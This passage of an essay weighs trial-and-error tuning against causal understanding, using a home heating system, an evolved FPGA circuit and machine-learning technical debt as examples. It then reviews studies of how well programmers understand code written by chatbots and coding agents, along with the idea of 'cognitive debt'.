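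Wentworth also gives the example of a company that refinances car loans. It can test hundreds of combinations of adverts and web pages and keep whichever brings in the most customers. Or it can study credit records and learn, for example, that borrowers with poor credit usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their scores within two years. The tests cost less and bring results directly, but the winning advert becomes less effective when the audience changes, and tests can compare only the ideas somebody thought to try. Relying on tests can also improve a metric without improving what it was meant to measure. Wentworth says that tests are everything to a startup with six months' money left, while someone planning over centuries would care only about understanding how the system works.

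Drug researchers face a similar choice. They can screen thousands of chemicals for an effect on some marker of a disease, or work out which factors cause which others. Screening is faster, but if none of the chemicals works, they have nothing to build on.

Black-box knowledge can still be well worth keeping. Wentworth repeats an account of manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. The South Americans who grew it removed the poison through elaborate preparation, though they couldn't necessarily have explained why it worked. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the preparation, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill. Chemistry later made it possible to check any recipe and breed safer plants, but many people had become sick before anyone knew something was missing. An owner who skips a step in the boiler's instructions because it seems pointless is taking the same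 kind of risk.

Some readers of Wentworth's post replied that general black-box methods are investments too. A person who knows a few simple games from game theory can use them to think about many situations, whereas detailed knowledge of people with car loans is useful mainly for selling them loans. One reader added that this can set employees against employers, since an employee gains more from a skill that works anywhere and an employer from the best answer to its own problem. Wentworth agreed that learning a general method is an investment, but said that what the method produces usually isn't, because each new problem means starting the tests again. (He also thought that game theory does have gears, since its models contain several agents that affect one another.)

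His distinction seems right, but the readers still have a good point. The homeowner might do best to spend her first ten hours learning to make a fair before-and-after comparison, which she could use on the heating, the fridge and the car.

### Working out whether it pays

Suppose that learning how the heating works takes her ten hours, and that she needs an hour a year to keep the knowledge fresh. A fault costs her six hours if she doesn't understand the system and two if she does, so understanding saves four hours a fault. With *n* faults a year, the time it takes to earn back the ten hours is

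years to pay back = 10 / (4n − 1)

At one fault a year, she gains three hours a year after upkeep and gets her ten hours back in 3.3 years. At three faults a year, she gains 11 hours a year and gets the ten hours back in about 11 months.

The six-hour figure applies only if she would otherwise struggle with the fault alone. If she could call an engineer instead, and each visit cost her about as much as she earns in three hours, understanding would save her only one hour per fault. The formula would then be 10 / (n − 1), and learning looks much less worthwhile.

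| Faults a year | Payback if she would otherwise struggle alone | Payback if she would otherwise call an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every 4 years | never | never |
| 1 every 2 years | 10 years | never |
| 1 | 3.3 years | never |
| 3 | 0.9 years | 5 years |

She can estimate the number of faults from old repair bills, and she should compare the payback time with how long she expects to keep the house. If she plans to move in two years, even one fault a year is too few to reach payback before she leaves.

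### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats all faults alike, but a rare disaster can matter more than all the ordinary ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a burst pipe that would do damage equivalent to 500 hours of her time, and that understanding the system would halve that chance. That would save her another 2.5 hours a year on average. With one ordinary fault a year, she would then recover the time she spent learning the system in 1.8 years instead of 3.3. But she can't learn the chance of a burst pipe from one house's repair bills, and a bad guess could easily reverse the answer.

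The ten hours of study are also the wrong preparation for some disasters. She needs only five minutes to find the water shutoff valve. An alarm and a yearly inspection by a qualified engineer will protect her from carbon monoxide better than study will.

The engineer's fee can change too. If only one company can service her controller, that company may double its charge, and each visit will then cost her six hours' earnings. Knowing how the controller works will help her only if she can get the parts and access the software. She might do better to buy a simpler model that any local engineer can repair, even if it runs a little less efficiently.

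The sum also counts only repairs, although understanding helps with improvements and with judging a specialist's advice. Suppose an installer recommends an 8 kW boiler. She knows her house needs 6 kW at −10 °C, so she asks what the other 2 kW are for. He says they are for heating tap water quickly, and she has no idea how much power that takes. By Hardwig's argument, she should let someone with the right training settle it. But the installer will earn more from the bigger boiler, and Hardwig accepted an interest in the answer as one reason for a layman to withhold trust. So she asks an engineer who has nothing to sell her. Her neighbour, who has never worked out how much heat his house needs, would probably have bought the 8 kW boiler without asking.

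## Improving a system without losing track of why it works

The homeowner may not need a new boiler if she insulates the house. But some of her old settings may then no longer suit the house, because the parts of a heating system affect one another.

### How the combinations multiply

Suppose her heating controller has ten settings, such as the night temperature, the morning start time and the temperature of the water in the radiators. Any two of them may interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the position of the other. The number of pairs among *n* settings is

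n(n − 1) / 2

Ten settings form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If each of the ten settings has only two positions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which would take nearly three years to test at one a night. Twenty such settings would take almost 2,900 years.

For example, insulation changes how much a lower night temperature saves. When the house lost 200 watts per degree, letting it average 3 degrees cooler for ten hours saved 6 kWh. With insulation reducing the loss to 150 watts per degree, the same drop saves 4.5 kWh, and the house will probably not cool as far because it loses heat more slowly. Somebody who tuned the night temperature before insulating has a setting that suits the house as it was before the work.

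People can still find good settings without trying every combination. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the weighted-wheel experiment that Wentworth retells. The wheel had 20,736 possible arrangements, from four weights with 12 positions each. Ninety people worked in chains of five, and each person had five trials and passed results on to the next. The fourth person typically got the wheel close to its highest possible speed, within 20 trials for the whole chain.

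The four weights can be arranged in 20,736 ways, but they affect the wheel's speed only through its centre of mass and its moment of inertia (roughly, how far the weight sits from the axle). The problem is easier for someone who knows this, because they can think about those two quantities instead of every arrangement.

Researchers disagree about how much the people in these experiments understood. The original team, in Lille, concluded that people could improve the wheel without causal understanding, while a team in Lyon that ran a similar experiment gave more credit to individual reasoning. Högberg and colleagues reproduced the Lille results but argue that the experiment can't show how people think because it records only what they do. That is a fair objection to using the experiment to support a theory of human evolution, but it matters less to the homeowner, who only needs to know that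 building a fast wheel is poor evidence of being able to explain why it is fast.

### A circuit that nobody designed

A computer can run such a search without understanding the system. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a circuit that a computer found by trial and error on a real chip.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a grid of small cells that a computer can rewire by loading new bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell in that corner computed and how it passed signals to its neighbours.

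The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it picked parents, favouring those with high scores, and often combined two of them. It then flipped an average of two or three bits in each new string. The 5,000 generations, about 250,000 trials,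 took two to three weeks.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the last stray spikes had gone, and the output switched cleanly whenever the tone changed.

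Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. Tracing the connections ruled out about half of the cells. Next, a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the score didn't fall. This left 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he fixed them. Fixing one of them made it much worse, although that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers meant each cell to act as a logic gate with two states, but physically the cells are amplifiers, and the search had kept any behaviour that raised the score.

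The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range, centred on about 31 °C, to which the chip had been exposed during the search. The output for the higher tone began to flicker when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, as did the output for the lower tone when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit's score fell by about 7% on a different region of the same chip.

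But the circuit was robust in some ways. It gave a steady, correct output for tones it had never received before, above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz. Another string from the final generation scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and a further 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

Thompson and a colleague later explained much of how the circuit worked. The unconnected cells lay beside signal paths whose delays mattered, and interfering with those cells probably altered the delays. They could not explain how the circuit measured time. They found no activity inside it during an input pulse, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

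Circuits evolved on newer chips have shown the same dependence on local conditions. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a chosen rate. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, it produced nothing on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within 6% of one another. The two circuits had different jobs, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* also reports a tone discriminator evolved on a modern chip.

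A search can also produce a more familiar design. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that some evolutionary algorithms had arrived at designs that inventors had already patented. The same article quotes two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who had trouble understanding how their evolved oscillators worked, even those that followed ordinary design rules.

Thompson didn't need a theory of the circuit, but he did need to understand his scoring. An earlier test that recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed because small improvements didn't raise the score. He also had to correct for slight measurement errors, because without the correction, circuits that just copied their input scored so well that the search got stuck on them.

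### "Changing anything changes everything"

Thompson ran his search once, in a laboratory, but companies keep systems produced by search running for years while many people alter them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes what Google's engineers had learned from doing this. Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data, so programmers don't have to write every rule. "Technical debt" is the extra work that results later from having moved quickly.

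"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a problem it calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add, remove or alter one input to a machine learning program, the program may come to use all its other inputs differently. Changing the learning settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

A small invented case shows how this happens. A program predicts how much heat the house needs from two outdoor thermometers, and the second one reads 2 degrees too warm. The program fits this formula to past records:

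heat needed = 100 W × (20 − first reading) + 100 W × (22 − second reading)

When it is 0 °C outside, the thermometers read 0 and 2, and the formula correctly gives 4,000 watts. Then somebody repairs the second thermometer, so it reads 0 and the prediction rises to 4,200 watts. The repair made the program less accurate because the 22 in the formula had been cancelling out the fault. If the owner throws the second thermometer away and fits the formula again, the weight on the first doubles to 200 watts per degree, though the first thermometer has not changed.

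Sculley and colleagues warned of the same problem when a model uses any input that another team might correct without notice. They also described teams that train a second model to correct the first one's answers, then a third to correct the second's. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the later models depend on its mistakes. In another example, a shop changes its product numbers and feeds both the old and new ones to its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model makes errors because it still relied on them for some products.

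The paper is an account of experience and doesn't count how often these things happened or how large the effects were. "Everything" is also a slogan, since many of the changes in a refitted model will be too small to matter. But the thermometers show that the mechanism is real, and an engineer can't tell which changes are small without checking. (Today's AI models come out of searches of this kind too.)

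### Making changes you can explain

An owner can avoid this position and keep improving the system if she works more slowly. Before each change, she writes down the meter reading she expects, as in the earlier test of her understanding.

She also changes one thing at a time. Sculley and colleagues describe engineers under deadline pressure who test several new inputs together, find that the group helps, and keep them all, including inputs that add nothing. Measuring after each change avoids this, but it can't reveal how changes interact. To learn that, she needs a designed experiment that varies several things together according to a plan.

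The smallest useful plan has two changes and four trials. Suppose she wants to know whether to tape the gaps around her windows and whether to draw thick curtains. She measures the heat used on four days when it is 0 °C outside:

| | Curtains open | Curtains drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No tape | 96 kWh | 91 kWh |
| Tape | 90 kWh | 89 kWh |

The tape alone saves 6 kWh and the curtains alone save 5, so she might expect to use 85 kWh with both, but the meter shows 89. The two savings overlap by 4 kWh, probably because the tape and the curtains stop some of the same cold air. If she already draws the curtains every night, the tape saves her only 2 kWh a day. She should repeat one or two of the test days before trusting this, because if identical days differ by 4 kWh, the overlap may be chance.

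Larger plans save more work. If ten settings interact only in pairs, there are 56 quantities to estimate: the baseline, ten separate effects and 45 pair effects. That takes at least 56 trials, compared with 1,024 to test every combination. Knowing the mechanism reduces the number again. Tape and curtains both affect the air at the window, so that pair is worth testing, but the temperature of the tap water has no obvious way to affect how much the curtains save.

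She then records why she made the change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can copy a technique without knowing why it works as long as the situation stays the same, but adapting it often requires that knowledge. The paper borrows an example from Plato, in which a traveller is better off knowing both which road leads to the town of Larissa and why it does.

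The note is most useful if it records what the reason depends on. If she writes "heating starts at 2:25 because the house loses 200 watts per degree", she can search her notes for every setting that depended on that figure once the insulation is in. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers be able to write a new configuration for a machine-learning system as a small change from the previous one and see the difference at a glance.

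From time to time she should also remove inputs and settings that the system doesn't need. The usual way to find them is to take out each one in turn and see whether the result gets worse. Sculley and colleagues advise running such tests regularly and rewarding teams for deleting inputs as much as for improving accuracy. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

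If two outdoor thermometers give the same information, removing either one does no harm, but removing both ruins the prediction. So she removes one thing, refits or retunes the rest, and tests again before removing another. Some settings matter only rarely. A frost-protection setting will seem useless in any test she runs in April, so she should find out what it was for before she deletes it.

Finally, she keeps the parts separable. Simon thought that many natural systems have separable parts, but Thompson points out that engineers make parts separable on purpose, by restricting how they affect each other. For example, sealing the draughts risks mould, but she can fit a humidity-controlled extractor fan in the bathroom to deal with the damp. Then, as long as the boiler doesn't need the draughts for air, she can decide whether to seal them based on how much heat they lose.

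### What happens after the insulation goes in

Suppose the homeowner and her neighbour both insulate their identical houses, and each house's heat loss falls from 200 to 150 watts per degree. Her meter reads 3 kW on a steady night at 0 °C, which confirms the drop. She already knows that the heat needed at −10 °C has fallen from 6 kW to 4.5 kW. Her old 5 kW boiler can now keep the house 33 degrees warmer than the air outside, so it will hold 20 °C down to about −13 °C.

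The neighbour has only his tuned settings, so he can't use a reading at 0 °C, as she did, to work out whether his old boiler can cope with −10 °C. He has to wait for a night that cold, which may not come for years.

She can also recalculate when the heating should start. Both houses drop to 17 °C overnight and should be back at 20 °C by seven. She knows from watching her house warm up that raising it by one degree takes about 2 kWh, so it needs 6 kWh on top of the heat it loses while warming up.

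warm-up time = 6 kWh / (boiler output − heat loss)

The house averages 18.5 °C while it warms. Before the insulation, it lost 3.7 kW at that temperature with 0 °C outside. That left 1.3 kW of the boiler's 5 kW for warming, which took about 4.6 hours. With the insulation, the house loses 2.8 kW, leaving 2.2 kW, so warming takes about 2.7 hours. She moves the start from 2:25 to about 4:15.

Her neighbour had found 2:25 by trial and error last winter. If he keeps that setting, his house will warm up almost two hours early, wasting a little under 1 kWh a night. He will be comfortable, so he may never notice. If he does, he can start the heating half an hour later each night and find the new time within a week. Searching again is sometimes easy, as it was for Thompson when he moved his circuit. It is harder when each trial is slow or risky, or when the owner has no sign that the old settings no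 longer fit.

### What an understandable design costs

The design she understands may perform worse than one found by search. Her extractor fan blows some warm air outside, and an untidy set of half-sealed draughts might keep the bathroom dry for less. Thompson thought he could reasonably claim that his circuit used much less of the chip than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would have to track the electrical effects of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by ruling out most possible circuits, including some of the best ones.

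Whether the price is worth paying depends partly on how often things change. Suppose a tuned timetable saves fuel worth three hours' pay a year compared with one she can explain. Each time the house or the household's habits change, retuning takes five hours and recalculating takes half an hour. The timetable she can explain saves 4.5 hours per change, so it comes out ahead if there are more than two changes every three years. (This leaves out the cost of learning the system and the chance of a rare disaster.)

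A search can also allow for change by testing each design under more conditions. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. That should help, but he pointed out that he couldn't test every combination, and this approach protects only against conditions that somebody thought to include.

Sculley and colleagues thought it rarely wise to accept a massive increase in complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy. But a tiny gain can be worth a lot to a company with enough customers. Searching for improvements by trial is the better choice when trials take little time or money and give accurate results, failures do little harm, and conditions will stay much as they are. A team whose system will need repairs in circumstances it can't test beforehand has more reason to put extra work into a design it can explain.

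The homeowner can also use search for one part of the system and understand the rest. She could let the controller find the morning start time, since a bad guess would only leave the house chilly at breakfast. She knows the start time should settle near 4:15 on a freezing night. If the heat starts coming on at 1:00, she will look for a cause, such as an open window.

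## When a tool or an AI system does the building

The homeowner worked out for herself when the heating should start. Suppose she now asks an AI system to write a program that calculates the start time every night. By lunchtime the program works, and she owns 200 lines of code that she has never read. If she used a chatbot, she at least copied the code into place herself, but a coding agent edits the files directly, so she may not have looked at them at all.

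When someone has an AI system write a program for them, it is possible that nobody understands the program. They also rely on a boiler that they couldn't have built, but an engineer somewhere understands how the boiler works.

Many programmers are now in a similar position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the shared version of the company's programs in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how well the staff understood the code they accepted. Several research teams have tested how well people understand code they produced with AI, but only on small programs.

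### Finding faults in your own program

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and software developers three short programming tasks, such as turning percentages into grades or calculating an invoice. Each person did one task alone, did another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. They read each description before learning how they would handle that task, so they had little reason to skim it in the hope of getting help. The researchers also did not tell them that a test would follow.

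They then planted faults in the two programs the person had produced and in a finished version of the third. In the heating program, such a fault might switch the boiler on above 20 °C instead of below it. The computer still accepted the altered programs, but they gave wrong results or crashed. Each person then searched for the faults without a chatbot or any other help.

| | Wrote it alone | Produced it with a chatbot | Had never seen it |
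|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marks in the wrong place | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

The modelled times allow for differences between people and tasks, and they keep a few very slow searches from dominating the average.

People understood the chatbot's code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. Writing the requests, trying out the answers and often correcting them seems to have taught them something about the code. They spent an estimated 22% less time per fault on code they had written themselves than on the chatbot's code, but the data would fit anything from 1% to 38%.

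Memory explains part of the gap. People said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs, compared with 34% of those they found in the chatbot's. Someone who remembers typing "below" can spot "above" without working out what the line does. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. Recall and comprehension are about equally useful to someone repairing a program the same day they wrote it.

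Producing a program with the chatbot took 14 minutes 31 seconds on average, about ten minutes less than the 24 minutes 41 seconds it took to write one alone. The later search for faults took only half a minute longer when the chatbot had been used. Counting only time, somebody would have to search the program about 20 times before writing it by hand became the faster choice.

But people also missed more faults. With four planted in each program, they missed roughly one extra fault for every three programs. If each missed fault later cost half an hour, a single search would use up the whole saving. (A program that has passed its tests will seldom contain four faults, so the usual cost should be lower than this.)

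People didn't spend the ten minutes on checking. In the screen recordings, about the same number ran the program and its tests regardless of how they had produced it. Ten of the 33 people interviewed admitted to checking the chatbot's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Among people who used the chatbot, those who kept more of its lines in the finished program, or pasted more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find each fault. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

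Before the search for faults, the researchers also asked people to rate how well they understood each program they had produced. Twelve of the 33 rated their own code higher, three rated the chatbot's code higher, and 18 rated both the same. Higher ratings went with faster fault-finding, so the ratings were more informative than you might expect from the research on zips and air pumps. But more than half the group noticed no difference. One participant said that code written by people was easier to follow, and gave as an example the unseen program, which a chatbot had also written.

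### When an agent edits the files

A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chatbot does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, in which each player placed two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Half the students had an agent that edited their files and showed them each change to accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

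The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. An AI model wrote the questions from templates, and the researchers checked samples for errors and differences in difficulty.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
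|---|---|---|
| Pick out the names that appear in it | 70% | 79% |
| Choose which of two equivalent snippets is in it | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of it is for | 63% | 86% |
| Say what would happen if it changed in a given way | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the choice between two snippets, so the students with the agent could barely recognise their own programs. That result mostly reflects memory, because people who type something are likely to recognise it afterwards whether or not they understand it. Their lower score on questions about what a piece of code is for, 63% against 86%, is better evidence that they understood less.

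The last row fits least well with the view that agents harm understanding, because the groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, which is part of working understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The questions do look answerable from general knowledge. In one, students see a snippet in which the program finds the status line by its name, and have to say what would happen if somebody renamed the line without changing the program. A student who knows how web pages work can answer that about any program. It would be harder to predict which other parts of the game a change might break without seeing those parts.

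A second test came closer to this. The students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a win for holding all four corners, coloured symbols, and a reset button. Everybody now had only the restricted chatbot. Only 16% had expected to extend their code. The students who had used the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. In their statistical model, the agent's better starting code raised its users' scores on the extension task by about 18 points, while poorer understanding lowered them by about 20. A further 6-point gain for these students was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the 18-point gain from better code, they would score about 14 points below students who had made an equally good first game without the agent.

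This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not the students' understanding. Students who understood their code may also have been better at web programming in ways that a short background quiz didn't pick up. It is still useful for an owner to know that, for small additions made soon afterwards, students did about as well with good code they understood poorly as with worse code they understood better.

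Among students with the restricted chatbot, those with stronger backgrounds built more accurate games. With the agent, weaker and stronger students did equally well, although the weaker ones still understood less of what they had submitted. A teacher or employer could not have told them apart from the finished games alone.

Students with the agent said it was more helpful and took less effort than the chatbot, but that they understood their code less well. They still preferred the agent, although the most popular choice was being able to switch between the two. "I didn't have to think at all," one student wrote. Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

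### Learning a new tool with AI help

The homeowner might accept not understanding her program but hope to learn something about programming from the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn this way with 52 regular users of the programming language Python. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Half had a chatbot that could write complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

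The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (The paper gives the gap as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, Tamkin's employer, gives averages of 50% and 67%.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Five people in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues similarly thought their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted faults.

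The chatbot group didn't finish significantly faster on average, although everyone in it completed both tasks and four of the 26 people without the chatbot did not. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the chatbot users into six groups.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
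| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who relied on the chatbot to fix errors were the slowest and the least informed. Those who asked it about concepts took only 2.5 minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 points higher. These results are only weak evidence for asking about concepts, because the groups were tiny and people chose their own methods. The two people at the bottom of the table might have scored well with any method.

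The quiz tested knowledge of the Trio library, so it doesn't show how well people knew the programs they had just made. A person can know a library well and forget what their own code does with it, or know that their program retries a failed download three times without being able to use the library for anything else.

### Small, null and delayed results

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Oertel and colleagues describe one by Qiao and colleagues, in which 15 people worked on an existing program. The AI assistant GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the program. People who checked the results often understood it better. In an experiment with 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. But the participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it,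 and struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere.

Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT*, watched ten advanced students extend an unfamiliar program, five of them with AI. Those five repeatedly handed parts of the work to the AI, but both groups showed the same kinds of problem-solving behaviour.

Experiments this small can easily miss a modest difference, so they don't contradict the larger ones. But they suggest that how people use the tool matters more than whether they have it.

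Nearly all these tests took place within an hour or two of the work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an exception, an experiment that tested students again two days later. In it, 55 students wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming and the web search group 69%. When the students then answered questions about the tasks from memory, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

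So the ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with but didn't forget faster. They had also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others, and some of the gap may come from spending less time with the code. Bergh and Vassar mention an earlier experiment on beginners learning Python in which AI help improved their programming but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately afterward or a week later.

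Two days is still a short time in the life of a program, and the programs were tiny. Each task in Oertel and colleagues' experiment needed a single function. Some of their participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program, which seems likely, but the experiment couldn't test this. Many participants in these studies were students, who may have had little practice at following other people's code.

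The researchers also used older or smaller AI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It is hard to say how better models would change the results. The chatbot in the fault-finding experiment often got the grading task wrong at first, so people had to study its code to correct it. They would have less reason to study a better model's code. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might also write code closer to what people expect, which would be easier to understand.

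Few people in the programming studies expected to have to explain or extend their code, which may have made the effects larger. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments, unrelated to programming, in which people did worse on an unexpected memory test after handing part of a task to a device. The loss almost disappeared when people knew the test was coming. A developer who knows she will be on call when the program fails may pay more attention.

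Reports from everyday work agree with the experiments but are weaker evidence. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when programming with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design. They said they found and fixed bugs about as much as they did without it.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers have started to call this gap in understanding "cognitive debt", modelled on "technical debt". Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, brought the term into wide use with a February 2026 blog post, *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt*. She drew on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that a program exists partly in the minds of its programmers.

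Storey described a team of students building a software product in a course she taught. About halfway through, they couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed technical debt, meaning messy code and hurried work. When she talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

The story illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence about its cause, because student teams could get into this state long before they had AI. It does show why the diagnosis matters, since a team that blames messy code will tidy the code and might end up with a neat program that they still can't safely change.

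Writers use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues applied it to people who had weaker connections between brain regions while writing essays with ChatGPT. Storey uses it to mean a team's loss of shared understanding, which she distinguishes from "intent debt", the loss of any record of what the program is for and why it is the way it is. Oertel and colleagues apply it to one person who doesn't understand a program well enough for a particular task.

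*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition of cognitive debt, as the gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding they need for their current or future work. By this definition, not knowing how a program works is a debt only when current or future work requires that knowledge. If the homeowner only ever wants to change the target temperature, she needs to know where one number is, but if she plans to replace the boiler, she needs to know every place where the program assumes 5 kW. A team member can also know very little about one part as long as a colleague knows it and is available.

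Cognitive debt differs from financial debt in some ways. A borrower knows how much she owes, but a team usually discovers the size of its cognitive debt only when something fails. Cognitive debt can also disappear without anyone gaining the missing knowledge. If the homeowner deletes her program next month, she will never need to understand it.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources on the subject, mostly articles by people who work in software. Several of these writers thought AI had made an old problem worse, since programmers were already copying code from websites without understanding it, though more slowly. The writers described debt building up unnoticed while the tests passed, and then engineers avoiding parts of a system they no longer trusted. One claimed that a ten-minute fix could become a four-hour investigation when nobody understood the system.

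Many of them worried about code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before merging them. Reviewers could once assume that the author understood the code and could answer questions about it. Now the author may be reading it for the first time too, and there is more of it to read. One writer found that the time saved on writing code went into reviewing it, so the work was finished no sooner.

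These sources can't show how common any of this is. People who write articles about cognitive debt are probably more worried about it than those who don't, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately didn't count how often each complaint appeared.

### Proposed remedies

The writers in the review propose many remedies, and three recur in various forms. They advise programmers to accept AI-written code only in changes small enough to read in one sitting, to merge nothing they can't explain, and to write down the reasons for each change. Tavantzis and colleagues collected these proposals without testing them, and call for research on whether the remedies work in real teams. The experiments give some indirect evidence.

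Small changes help anybody who follows the advice to change one thing at a time. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already ask the AI for less code at once because they have trouble understanding more. Among the students who used the agent, those with shorter main files also tended to understand them better. But the experiment didn't control the length of the code, and students who understood their program well may have asked for a shorter one.

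Reading each change seems to help students understand the code, but less than writing it themselves. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on questions about their code, while six who let changes through by sending the next request averaged 62%. The students who went file by file also had stronger backgrounds, which accounts for some of the difference, and they still scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves.

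Explaining a change before merging it can expose missing steps in a programmer's understanding, as it did with zips and air pumps. One programmer in the review has an agent that asks questions about new code and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. The two people who questioned the chatbot about its code scored 86% on the Trio quiz, which is consistent with this approach, but two people are too few to support it. A programmer could also pass without learning much by asking the AI for an explanation and repeating it. A stricter reviewer would ask what should happen if one line changed, then change that line to check the answer.

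Written reasons are the least tested of the three in these experiments. After each request, the agent gave students a summary of what it had changed, and they still understood less than the other group. But the proposal is to record why a change was made, as the homeowner does in her notes on the heating, along with the alternatives the programmer rejected. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest testing whether access to such reasons helps people understand and change AI-written programs.

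Each remedy also takes up some of the time the AI saved. In the fault-finding experiment, the AI saved about ten minutes per program, so a five-minute explanation would take half of that. A team under pressure to deliver will be tempted to skip the explanation, especially if nothing has gone wrong lately. Managers can make this worse by scoring individuals on how well they understand the code, because people will then hide what they don't know. Tavantzis and colleagues advise measuring understanding only across the whole team, and using the result to choose what to review together.

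### Letting the AI do the repairs

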